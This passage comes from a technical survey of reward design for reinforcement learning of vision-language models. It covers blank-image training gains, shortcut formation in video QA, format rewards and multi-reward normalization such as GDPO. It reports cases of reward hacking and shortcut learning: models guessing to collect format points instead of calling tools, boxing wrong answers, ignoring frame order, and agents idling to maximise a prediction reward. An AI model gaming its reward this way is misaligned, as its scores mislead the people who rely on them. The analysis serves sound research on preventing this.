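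The text versions gained more than the picture versions, which should have gained most if training had improved vision. The gap between them widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training with real images and 7.9 after training with black ones. Most of this widening comes from all the scores rising together. Accuracy on the picture versions was 65% of accuracy on the text versions before training, 59% after training with real images and 62% after training with black ones, so neither kind of training made the picture versions easier relative to the text versions. Real images did help on some outside tests. Xiang and colleagues report clearly larger gains with real images than with black ones on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench.

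Xiang and colleagues deleted training text as well as images to find out what the blind model learns from. The model's best gain on MathVerse during training was still 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted, but close to zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, a set of school mathematics and science questions, the gain fell from 19.0 points to less than one. Deleting only the numbers, only the formulas or only the background seldom removed the effect, although answer options mattered a good deal in mathematics. Thousands of problems can teach a model which formulas usually go with which wording, even if each problem is unsolvable without its diagram.

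Learning the answer format explains only part of the gain from blind training. In a further experiment with blank images, Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that rewarding a three-billion-parameter model for format alone raised its average score by about 1.3 points, while rewarding it for the answer alone raised it by 3.3. Ye and colleagues looked only at questions where the model gave a usable answer before training, and blind training still produced about half the gain of normal training.

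When Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model with a random diagram for each problem, it averaged 54.2, compared with 53.5 when trained with the correct diagrams. They suggest that normal training rewards many poor responses that happen to be right, while training with corrupted images rewards fewer but better ones. This explanation is a guess, and the 0.7-point difference may be due to chance. When they used 15 rollouts per question instead of 5, the lead of normal training over blank-image training grew from 0.4 points to 1.2, so the correct images did help somewhat.

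They also plotted the trained model's attention, meaning how heavily it weights each part of its input as it writes. The model still attended to the image. The plot covers only one example, so the 23-point fall with blank test images is much better evidence that the model uses the image.

### When the task cannot be answered blind

In all these experiments, the text of the training questions could help the model answer them. Ye and colleagues next wrote questions that a model cannot answer from text. Each image is a plot of labelled points, and a typical question asks for the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it. Each plot is paired with another for which the same question has a different answer. In one pair, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and at (6, −1) in the second. Without the image, an untrained model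 was right 0.3% of the time.

Training used standard GRPO with a fixed vision encoder and an ordinary reward, half for the right answer and half for the format. The training plots had 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Accuracy was zero on gray test images. Thirty steps of training on gray images gave essentially no gain in any of four runs.

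The gray-image control is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that cannot see the plot almost never earns the answer reward (about 3% of the time at step 30) and so has almost nothing to learn from. In a more convincing control, Ye and colleagues kept the training images but added a caption to each prompt, from which the model could read off the answer. That model earned nearly full reward but learned much less about using the images. When tested on images alone, it had gained 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the model trained without captions.

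Another experiment varied the training data while keeping the reward the same. After 30 steps on ordinary ViRL39K questions, accuracy on the 20-point plots had fallen by 1.0 point. Training on plots alone raised it by 33.0 points, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from the untrained model's 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture with one third plots raised plot accuracy by 27.5 points and left accuracy on ordinary questions at 51.9%, so the mixture is the better choice overall.

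It is less clear how far the skill extends. It carried over to a separate set of coordinate plots, where accuracy on pairs of twins rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Scores on tables and on plots in a different style changed by at most 5.3 points, and the skill has not been tested on photographs.

Ordinary training can also damage perception. Ye and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K with real images for 400 steps, this time updating the vision encoder too. Its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at locating a named point and reading its position fell from 45.5% to about 41%. Several settings differed from the shorter runs, so the cause is uncertain.

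Outcome rewards have also helped on visual puzzles. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that training with them raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score by 4.8 points, from a starting score of 13.1%. The training helped less with visual tracking, a skill that is hard to put into words.

### How a shortcut forms during training

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after training. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, followed one as it trained. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about videos with the reward

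$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and $f$ is 1 for the right format. The last term is a penalty. Xu shuffles the frames of the video and asks again, and $h$ is 1 if the answer was right and stays the same. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure the shortcut, Xu counts how many answers to separate test questions survive shuffling.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answers unchanged by shuffling, late in training | Accuracy |
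|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Without a penalty, the share of unchanged answers stayed at 75–78% for about 16 steps, then climbed to about 91% over roughly the next dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. With $\lambda=1$, the share rose to 89% and then fell to 67%, so the shortcut formed and later partly reversed. With $\lambda=2$, the share came under control earlier but fluctuated more.

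Xu also tested when to introduce the penalty, taking the unpenalized model at three points and training it for 50 more steps with $\lambda=1$. The share fell to 60% when the penalty began before the rise and to 74–78% when it began during the rise, but stayed at 78–88% when it began afterwards. Xu concludes that a penalty works best early. That seems plausible, but 50 steps may be too few to undo an established behavior, since the run that did reverse had 150.

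A bigger problem is that the penalty can make a right answer earn less than a wrong one. At $\lambda=1$, an answer that stays right when the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. At $\lambda=2$, the right answer earns −1. The penalty also applies to legitimate answers to questions where frame order doesn't matter, such as the colour of a car. Xu attributes the fall in accuracy to the loss of answers that the shortcut had inflated, but some of it probably comes from penalising these legitimate answers.

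The measure has the same limitation. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model can watch the whole video and still give the same answer. Three quarters of the answers were already insensitive to order at the start. The sudden rise is still striking, but it shows only that outcome training made this one model's answers less sensitive to the order of events, not that the model stopped watching the video.

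### Long reasoning and loss of perception

A model can also use the image at first, then rely on it less as it writes. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three reasoning VLMs at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell as the reasoning continued. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, it fell by more than 2% from its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

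GPT-5 then sorted the mistakes of one of the models, Vision-R1. About 55% were perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were logic errors. For more than half of the perception errors, the model had given the right answer at an earlier interruption. This last figure overstates the harm, because each interruption gives the model another chance to guess right.

Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to "visual forgetting", a decline in attention to the image as the reasoning gets longer. In one example they plot, the image's share of attention falls to almost nothing by the end. Some decline is inevitable, because the image competes with more and more text. Their intervention is better evidence, since inserting the image again at four points during the reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5%. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found lower accuracy and more hallucination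 in reasoning-trained models on general visual benchmarks. *Remember-R1* (2026) still describes the problem as a key weakness of current models.

An answer reward doesn't correct this, because a right answer reinforces the passages where the model lost track of the image as well as those where it read the image carefully. To address this, Tian and colleagues also reward the model for judging visual claims correctly partway through its reasoning, an approach covered in a later section.

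### What blind gains mean for the reward

Blind gains show that an answer reward can raise scores on visual benchmarks by improving skills other than vision, such as choosing formulas, calculating and presenting an answer. A higher score after training on images is therefore weak evidence that a model sees better. To support that claim, researchers need to train a second model on blank images, with the same questions and reward, and compare the two on real images.

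A blind-trained model that solves more geometry problems when it gets the diagrams is doing the intended task better, so blind gains are not by themselves reward hacking. They also do not show that the trained model ignores images. The medical model comes closer to reward hacking, since its accuracy on PMC-VQA rose by 19 points with gray images but only 7 with real ones.

The coordinate plots show that an answer reward can teach a model to look at the image if looking is the only way to earn the reward, so blind gains don't rule this out. But the program that generated those plots had every answer and could move one point at a time. Doing the same for photographs, medical scans or charts from real documents is much harder, which is one reason many researchers leave their questions as they are and change the reward.

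## Rewards for output format

The simplest addition to an answer check is a reward for format. It is mainly meant to ensure that the verifier can find the answer and score it, and it does little about visual shortcuts. *STVG-R1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives one point to a response with the usual tags around its reasoning and its answer, and zero otherwise. *Dr. Seg* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up four format checks worth one point each, including one for a final answer in the right data structure and one for reasoning that does not repeat itself. Its accuracy reward is at most one point, so format makes up four fifths of the maximum reward.

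Programs can easily extract the wrong answer from free text. If a response to the sales question ends with "sales were 40 higher in 2023 than in 2021", a program that takes the last number gets 2021. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based mostly on text experiments, recommends a fixed slot for the answer, no credit if the slot is missing, and comparison by value so that 1/2 matches 0.5. In one of Verma's evaluations, a model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning before it reached the slot, and a fallback rule took a number from the middle of the reasoning, which made the model look broken. The model scored 90.5% with a longer limit, the thinking mode off and only answers in the slot counted.

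A strict check that accepts an answer only in a designated slot already enforces the format, because a right answer outside the slot earns nothing. Adding format points only makes a wrong answer in the right format earn more than a malformed response. Whether that helps depends on what the model does before training.

### Formats the model already produces

In two experiments, a format reward had no measurable effect. In *Video-ToC*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 worked examples about videos, then ran GRPO with and without the format reward.

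| Training | MMVU | MVBench | VideoMME | Responses in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With format reward | 66.2 | 64.7 | 58.6 | 100% |
| Without format reward | 66.1 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 100% |

STVG-R1 trains the same base model to find a described person or object in a video and to identify when the described event starts and ends. Its reward is the sum of the overlap between the predicted and actual time spans, a point for the right object and a point for correct format. Removing the format point left the training curves nearly identical, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the fact that the base model already tended to use the tags.

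Both results follow from the GRPO formula. If every rollout in a group earns the format point, each reward and the group mean rise by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. These ablations therefore show that a format reward is harmless when the model already follows the format, but they don't show what happens when it doesn't.

### A new tag

Dr. Seg needed its format reward. The model uses boxes and points to mark objects that fit a description, and a separate segmentation model then outlines them. Sun and colleagues wanted the reasoning to include passages about visual details inside a new "look" tag. They trained the model with and without a reward for this tag, and also with other words in place of "look". The score is the average percentage overlap between predicted and true outlines on ReasonSeg, a benchmark whose descriptions take some reasoning to understand.

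| Word in the tag | Reward for the tag | Words per response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | yes | 148 | 67.8 |
| Look | no | 74 | 65.8 |
| Wait | yes | 95 | 65.6 |
| Unrelated word | yes | 90 | 64.9 |

Without the reward, the model did not produce the tag reliably, and it scored about the same as the method Dr. Seg builds on, which scored 65.5. Unlike in the previous two experiments, the verifier doesn't need this tag. A response can earn the full answer reward without a "look" passage, though not without answer tags, so only a separate reward can teach the model to write the passage.

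It is less clear that the habit helps much. When Sun and colleagues added the tag to the older method and changed nothing else, the score rose only from 65.5 to 66.1, and scores on two easier benchmarks fell slightly. The rise to 67.8 also required a finer-grained accuracy reward, which had no effect on ReasonSeg by itself. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two changes reinforce each other, which may be right, but they give no error bars. The wording of the tag seems to matter more than the extra structure, since "wait" and unrelated words gave almost no improvement. Prompting the older model for "look" passages without training it to write them lowered its score to 59.6.

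The tag reward also checks only that the passage exists, so a model could fill it with a false description of the image and still receive the reward.

### How format points can reward guessing

He, Qu and colleagues (*FrameThinker*, 2025) found that one format reward did harm. Their model answers questions about long videos over several turns. It starts with a few frames spread across the whole video, and in each turn it can request frames from a particular stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. The model had learned these commands from 2,392 examples before reinforcement learning.

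When the reward included format points, the number of actions dropped rapidly early in training. He and colleagues attribute this to the risk of each action. A request for frames can contain a format error, which earns zero, but a plain guess is easy to format correctly and reliably earns the format points.

This incentive can be strong. Suppose each question has four options. A model that guesses always gives a well-formed response and is right 25% of the time. A model that uses its tools gives a well-formed response 60% of the time, and half of those responses are right, so it earns the answer reward 30% of the time.

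| Strategy | Well formed | Right and well formed | Average reward, answer only | Average reward, answer plus format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 100% | 25% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Use tools | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Using tools receives a slightly higher reward than guessing when only the answer is rewarded, but guessing receives a much higher reward with equal weights. GRPO will then tend to make guesses more likely when a group contains both kinds of rollout.

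A smaller format weight helps only if it is quite small. If format is worth $w$ times as much as the answer, guessing earns $0.25+w$ and using tools earns $0.30+0.6w$, so guessing earns more whenever $w$ is above 0.125. Among the answer-to-format weightings in the earlier sections, 0.95 to 0.05 is well below this limit ($w \approx 0.05$), 0.9 to 0.1 is just below it ($w \approx 0.11$), and 1 to 0.5 is far above it ($w = 0.5$).

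The risk that the model will stop calling tools is greatest at the start of training. If it learned to write its tool calls correctly 90% of the time, and half of those responses were still right, guessing would earn more reward only if $w$ were above 2. The format reward encourages correct tool calls, but it also encourages making no calls, which is easier to learn. Once the model stops calling tools, it no longer produces the rollouts it needs to learn to call them correctly.

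He et al. left out the format reward. A malformed action already ends the rollout and forfeits the answer reward, so training still favours correct commands. Their final model for this experiment scored 56.1% on Video-Holmes, a benchmark of questions that require combining clues from a video, using about 10 frames per video. The untrained model scored 27.8% with 32 frames. Most of that gain must come from the rest of the training, which used the benchmark's own training questions. The ablation plots how often the model acted, so it is better evidence that behaviour changed than that accuracy suffered.

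### Paying for format only when the answer is right

Verma describes the same problem on tasks without tools. If a model cannot yet solve the problems but can easily put a number in a box, it learns to box wrong answers. The format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, so the rise in total reward looks like progress. Verma's remedy is to reward format only when the answer is also right.

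In the invented example, this doubles the reward for each right answer and gives no reward for anything else. Guessing then earns 0.50 and using tools earns 0.60, so using tools earns more whatever the weight.

With a strict verifier, though, the conditional reward has the same effect as the answer reward alone. A right answer in the slot earns 2 instead of 1, every other response earns 0, and GRPO's normalization cancels the factor of two. The condition makes a difference only if the verifier can also recognize right answers outside the slot. In the chart example from the first section, rollout B had the right answer but no tags, and equal weights gave it an advantage of −0.58. If the format point depends on a right answer, the four rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The tagged answer still gets the larger advantage, but the update no longer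 discourages the untagged one.

Without a separate format reward, a model that gets no answers right receives no signal. Adding points for format would teach it the layout, but nothing else if the task is too hard. Supervised training is a safer way to teach layout. Tan and colleagues' supervised training took 6.5 GPU hours, and after the full training every test response had the right format.

Verma also tried the condition on a harder case, a text model that answers questions with a search engine. The first reward added an answer score, a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supports, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then changed the reward to

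$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B,$$

where $F$ is the answer score from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $B$ is the sum of the other terms. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a right one. According to Verma, this stopped the exploitation. The test concerns conditional rewards in general, since malformed calls were only one of the terms. It also has a side effect: a wrong answer now costs the same with malformed calls as without them.

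### Separating wrong answers from malformed ones

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, take the opposite view and want the reward to distinguish wrong responses from malformed ones. Under a strict right-or-wrong check, both get 0, so the score does not show whether the model misread the image or merely misplaced its answer. Their method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a malformed response. A separate language model adds a small score for agreement in meaning with the correct answer.

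Under GRPO, the three-level reward is equivalent to giving equal points for answer and format. Equal points give 2, 1 and 0 in the same three cases. The three-level reward is 1 lower in each case, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group mean. The incentive to guess is therefore unchanged. In the invented example, guessing earns 0.25 and using tools earns −0.10, the same gap of 0.35 as before. Tang and colleagues trained without tools on questions about exams, medical images and documents, so this incentive had little chance to cause problems.

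Their main concern is that a trained model may do well only with the instructions it saw in training. They tested this on seven benchmarks, first with the training instructions, then with reworded ones, and then with more drastic changes to the questions and images. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first test, in points. "Several templates" is plain GRPO trained with five versions of the instructions.

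| Training | Reworded, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reworded, Qwen3-VL-8B | Drastic changes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Drastic changes, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +0.3 | −11.4 | −11.6 |
| GRPO | −2.9 | −1.3 | −14.8 | −14.7 |
| GRPO, several templates | −1.1 | −0.9 | −13.5 | −13.4 |
| Prompt-Invariant RLVR | −0.1 | −0.5 | −12.9 | −12.6 |

Plain GRPO made both models more sensitive to wording. On MathVista, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 68.4 to 70.1 with the training instructions. With reworded instructions, however, the trained model scored 65.7, while the untrained model scored 69.6. Prompt-Invariant RLVR prevented most of this loss, but on GMAI-MMBench, a medical benchmark, rewording lowered its score by 2.7 points on both models, about twice as much as with several templates. The large drops in the last two columns come mainly from MathVista, where the changes turned multiple-choice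 questions into open ones and lowered every model's score by 47 to 49 points.

The three-level reward probably accounts for little of the improvement. The method also trains on the five templates, perturbs the model's internal representation of the instructions, and penalizes changes in the model's output. Rewording changed scores on the three exam benchmarks by an average of −2.3 points with plain GRPO and −0.6 with training on several templates. Adding the three-level reward to the templates brought the average change to 0.0, and adding the perturbations as well brought it to +0.6. Tang and colleagues treat differences within 1.5 points as inconclusive and say that the ablation does not isolate the reward's contribution.

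Their own theory also suggests that the templates matter. If every training prompt requests a boxed answer, a model that always boxes its answer earns the same reward as one that follows whatever format the instructions request, however the format is scored. Telling the two apart requires prompts that request different formats.

### When to use a format reward

A practical first step is to sample some responses before training and count how many are well formed. Tang and colleagues derive a formula that shows why this number matters. Let $p_f$ be the chance that a response is well formed and $p_c$ the chance that its answer is right, and assume that the two are independent. Under a strict answer check, the share of the reward's variance that remains among well-formed responses, where only correctness matters, is

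$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}.$$

If half the answers are right, this share rises from 71% to 95% as the proportion of well-formed responses rises from 60% to 95%. A format reward can improve little when 95% of responses are already well formed. At 60%, the format does need improving, but a short round of supervised training is usually a better way to do that than a format reward, especially if the model has to use tools.

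A separate format reward makes most sense for a structure that the verifier does not need, such as the "look" tag, because the model won't learn it from the answer reward. Researchers then have to show that the structure improves performance on the task. For a layout that the verifier does need, a format reward with a small weight can help when there are no examples to imitate, provided that a guess is not much easier to format correctly than a worked-out answer. Even then, as in the chart example, format alone decides the update when all the answers in a group are equally right or wrong. Plotting format and accuracy separately during training is therefore safer, since their sum can rise while the model learns only the layout.

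## Combining several rewards in one update

Format is often one of several extra reward terms. *AesCode* (2026), which trains a model to write code from a prompt and a reference image, uses seven rewards that differ in scale and difficulty. Training can go wrong even when each reward is sound, because GRPO normalizes only their total, and this can hide or exaggerate differences in the separate rewards.

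### Adding before normalizing

Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the model writes two rollouts per question. On one question the first rollout fails both checks and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. On another question the second rollout passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The distance from the mean is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the standard deviation doubles too, from 0.71 to 1.41. Both groups get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so passing two checks produces no larger update than passing one. (These figures divide by $n-1$ inside the standard deviation. The earlier examples divide by $n$, which would give −1 and +1 in both cases.)

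The example comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. Their method normalizes each reward first and adds afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_i^{k}-\mathrm{mean}(R^{k})}{\mathrm{std}(R^{k})}$$

$R_i^k$ is reward $k$ of rollout $i$, and $w_k$ is its weight. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, the better rollout gets an advantage of +0.71 if it passes one more check than the other and +1.41 if it passes two more.

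They also say that GDPO recovers a signal when three rollouts all total 1 in different ways, but this is false for two equally weighted rewards. If the rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel.

All the experiments are on text. The models learned to call software tools (rewards for correct calls and for format), to solve competition mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens (rewards for the answer and for length), and to write programs. The table gives some of the results in percent.

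| Model and test | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calls | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calls | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME mathematics | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME mathematics | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, CodeContests | Tests passed | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |

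In the mathematics runs on the smaller model, accuracy under GRPO began to fall after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply. Liu, Dong and colleagues call this a partial collapse. With GDPO, accuracy kept rising until the runs ended at step 500, though on AIME it only returned to about its starting level, with much shorter responses. With the larger models, GRPO was slightly ahead on a few benchmarks.

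The experiments don't show that the erased differences caused the decline, because normalizing each reward separately also changes how much it counts. The chart example from the first section, in which rollout B has the right answer but no tags, illustrates this change in weight.

| Rollout | Add first, equal weights | Normalize first, equal weights | Normalize first, 0.95 answer, 0.05 format |
|---|---|---|---|
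| A (right, tags) | +1.73 | +1.58 | +0.98 |
| B (right, no tags) | −0.58 | −0.73 | +0.86 |
| C and D (wrong, tags) | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.92 |

With equal weights, separate normalization scores the right answer without tags below the wrong answers. Only one rollout in the group lacks tags, and dividing by a small standard deviation gives a rare fault a large penalty. GDPO therefore still needs sensible reward weights.

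Verma's book on reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026), reports four runs of GDPO variants on text, none of which beat a baseline that gives the extra rewards only for correct answers. The book attributes this to normalizing each reward separately, which dilutes the correctness signal. This evidence is weak because one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

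In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) found that GDPO scored about two points higher than GRPO on average on visual questions. Their models summarize an image as a list of relations, then answer from that list alone. The models are rewarded for the answer, the format, and a list that is short but sufficient. Under GRPO, the rewards fell sharply towards the end of training in most settings. GDPO's advantage depended heavily on the supervised training that came first. A Qwen2.5-VL-7B model whose supervised training included only correct reasoning reached 53.8% on MathVerse with GDPO and 47.8% with GRPO. When supervised training also included incorrect reasoning, the scores were 54.2% and 54.1%. Chen and colleagues did not isolate what made GDPO more stable.

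### A small weight can have a large effect

Giving the answer a weight of 0.9 and format a weight of 0.1 looks like a safe way to keep format in its place. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and one response also breaks the format. Seven rollouts earn 0.1 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.0875, so the malformed response lies 0.0875 below it and the others lie 0.0125 above it. The standard deviation is

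$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0875^2 + 7\times 0.0125^2}{8}} \approx 0.0331,$$

and the malformed response gets an advantage of −0.0875/0.0331, or about −2.6. Halving the format weight halves every number in this calculation, including the standard deviation, so the advantage stays the same, as it did in the chart example with four wrong answers.

If one of the well-formed answers had been right, the weight would have worked as intended. The right answer would get +2.63, the other well-formed ones −0.33 and the malformed one −0.66. The malformed answer would then be 0.33 below the well-formed wrong ones, compared with 3.02 below in the group where every answer is wrong.

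Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that combining rewards can make training fail. Wang trained text agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Agents had up to 50 steps to finish a task and earned 10 points if they succeeded. They also received a small reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, for correctly predicting what they would observe next. When every rollout in a group failed, differences in prediction could dominate the update. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, until they predicted perfectly and almost never finished a task. The table gives final success rates for the four-billion-parameter model.

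| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO, task reward only | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, leaving out groups in which every rollout failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately (two runs) | 31.2%, 42.2% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Cutting the coefficient to 0.03 or 0.01 left success at 1% or less. Separate normalization prevented the collapse, but the agents still did worse than with the task reward alone. Not dividing by the standard deviation worked better, although the prediction reward still added nothing. Many of these settings had only one run, and the agents worked from text, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The collapse is well established, since it happened at every coefficient, group size and model size that Wang tried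 in ALFWorld.

Leaving out the division does not always help. When Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it on tool calls, 0% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's test responses followed the required format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. GRPO probably taught the format mainly through groups with equally good tool calls, where the division amplifies small differences in the format reward. If so, the same amplification that ruined Wang's agents was useful here, because the small reward was for something the model needed to learn.

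With GDPO, the weight keeps its effect because it multiplies a reward that is already normalized. In the example with eight wrong answers, the malformed response gets 0.1 × (−2.65), or about −0.26, before the batch rescaling. The range of a reward also matters less. In *SeGDeP* (2026), a method for outlining objects from descriptions that require reasoning, the format reward gives a point for each of the first four question-and-answer pairs in the reasoning, smaller amounts for further pairs, and a point for a readable final answer, so it can approach 6. If such a reward were added to an overlap score between 0 and 1, it would dominate even with equal weights, but normalizing each reward separately prevents this.

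### Easy rewards come first

A model usually learns an output format within a few dozen steps but learns a hard visual task much more slowly. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) plot this in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* for a two-billion-parameter VLM learning to tell apart similar flowers, cars and aircraft. The format reward levels off early, while the accuracy reward is still climbing. Their remedy, Multi-reward Normalization, appeared in January 2026, the same month as GDPO, and uses the same idea without the batch rescaling. The table compares it with plain GRPO when training uses only the answer and format rewards and updates all of the model's weights.

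| Method | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.0 | 68.6 | 94.7 |
| Multi-reward Normalization | 75.1 | 70.7 | 95.1 |

The gains were similar, from 0.6 to 1.5 points, when training updated only a small set of added weights. Each comparison used a fixed random seed, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

A format reward that every rollout earns has no effect on the update, even though it dominates a graph of total reward. Zhu and colleagues argue that this saturated reward dilutes the accuracy reward, but any dilution must happen before saturation, while format scores still vary, or afterward, when a rollout occasionally breaks the format. Normalizing each reward separately also magnifies these occasional format errors, which may be why the gains are small.

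A reward that is easy to earn does more damage when it competes with the main one. In the mathematics experiments of Liu, Dong and colleagues, the models earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps with both GRPO and GDPO, while their accuracy dropped. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit (by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME). Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint.

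What worked better was to pay the length reward only for right answers, the same condition that Verma applied to format. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2%. Conditional rewards and separate normalization therefore worked best together, although Verma's book presents them as alternatives. (Other methods adjust the weights during training to keep a constraint satisfied, or let the weight of a process reward decay; both come up in later sections.)

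### Rewards that pull against each other

Image captions have no single right answer, so they need several rewards, and those rewards often conflict. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses three. The first is precision, the share of a caption's claims that a judge model confirms and that refer to something a person could point to in the image. The second is recall, the share of the facts in a reference caption that the new caption covers. The third is a language model's score for clarity and fluency, which counts only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference.

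A short caption with a few safe claims has high precision and low recall, and a long, careless one has the reverse. Adding the two rewards can give these captions almost equal totals, and GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation. In this invented group, precision and recall have equal weights.

| Caption | Precision | Recall | Total | Add first | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few safe claims | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.71 | −0.01 |
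| Many careless claims | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | −0.71 | −0.01 |
| Balanced | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 | +1.41 | +0.03 |

Ye, Saveris and colleagues prove that under GRPO a caption's advantage depends only on its total reward, not on the mix of rewards behind it, and that normalizing each reward separately before adding them avoids this limitation. In the example, this method still hardly separates the first two captions, but it keeps a lead of 0.01, which may be only judging error, from causing a full-sized update.

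They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with equal weights. DCScore measures whether a caption is correct and complete, CaptionQA measures whether it helps answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares it directly with other captions.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
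| Rewards normalized first | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Normalized first, no writing reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Adding the rewards first made the model worse than no training at all. Ye, Saveris and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's difficulty in learning fine differences from several rewards at once. The shorter captions suggest a more specific explanation, that the model may have learned to avoid mistakes by claiming little. This apparently happened in a separate run with normalized rewards but no length condition, where average length fell to 81 and DCScore to 39.0. The 14-point DCScore gap is far larger than the two-point average gain on visual questions, but it comes from one ablation on one small model.

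The last row shows why the extra reward terms are useful. Without the writing reward, the model scored higher on two of the three benchmarks, but its captions nearly doubled in length and lost far more head-to-head comparisons.

### Noisy scores

A judge model may give slightly different scores to equally good responses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise. If eight responses are equally good, their rewards differ only by noise, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that noise into advantages of the usual size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a lower bound on the update's error that grows as the reward variance shrinks.

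Li, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter text model on open-ended requests with a learned quality score. Removing the division raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard. On mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, finds that it helps there, most consistently in the middle of training, because it adapts the update size to each question. The division is therefore reasonable with an exact answer check but risky with a judge whose scores lie close together.

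GDPO does not avoid this problem, because it divides every reward by its own standard deviation. A judge score that is mostly noise can then vary as much as the answer reward, whereas in a plain sum the larger differences in answer reward would outweigh it. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied a quality score by a diversity score, which worked about as well as adding normalized scores and required no weight tuning.

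### Which added rewards are safe in principle

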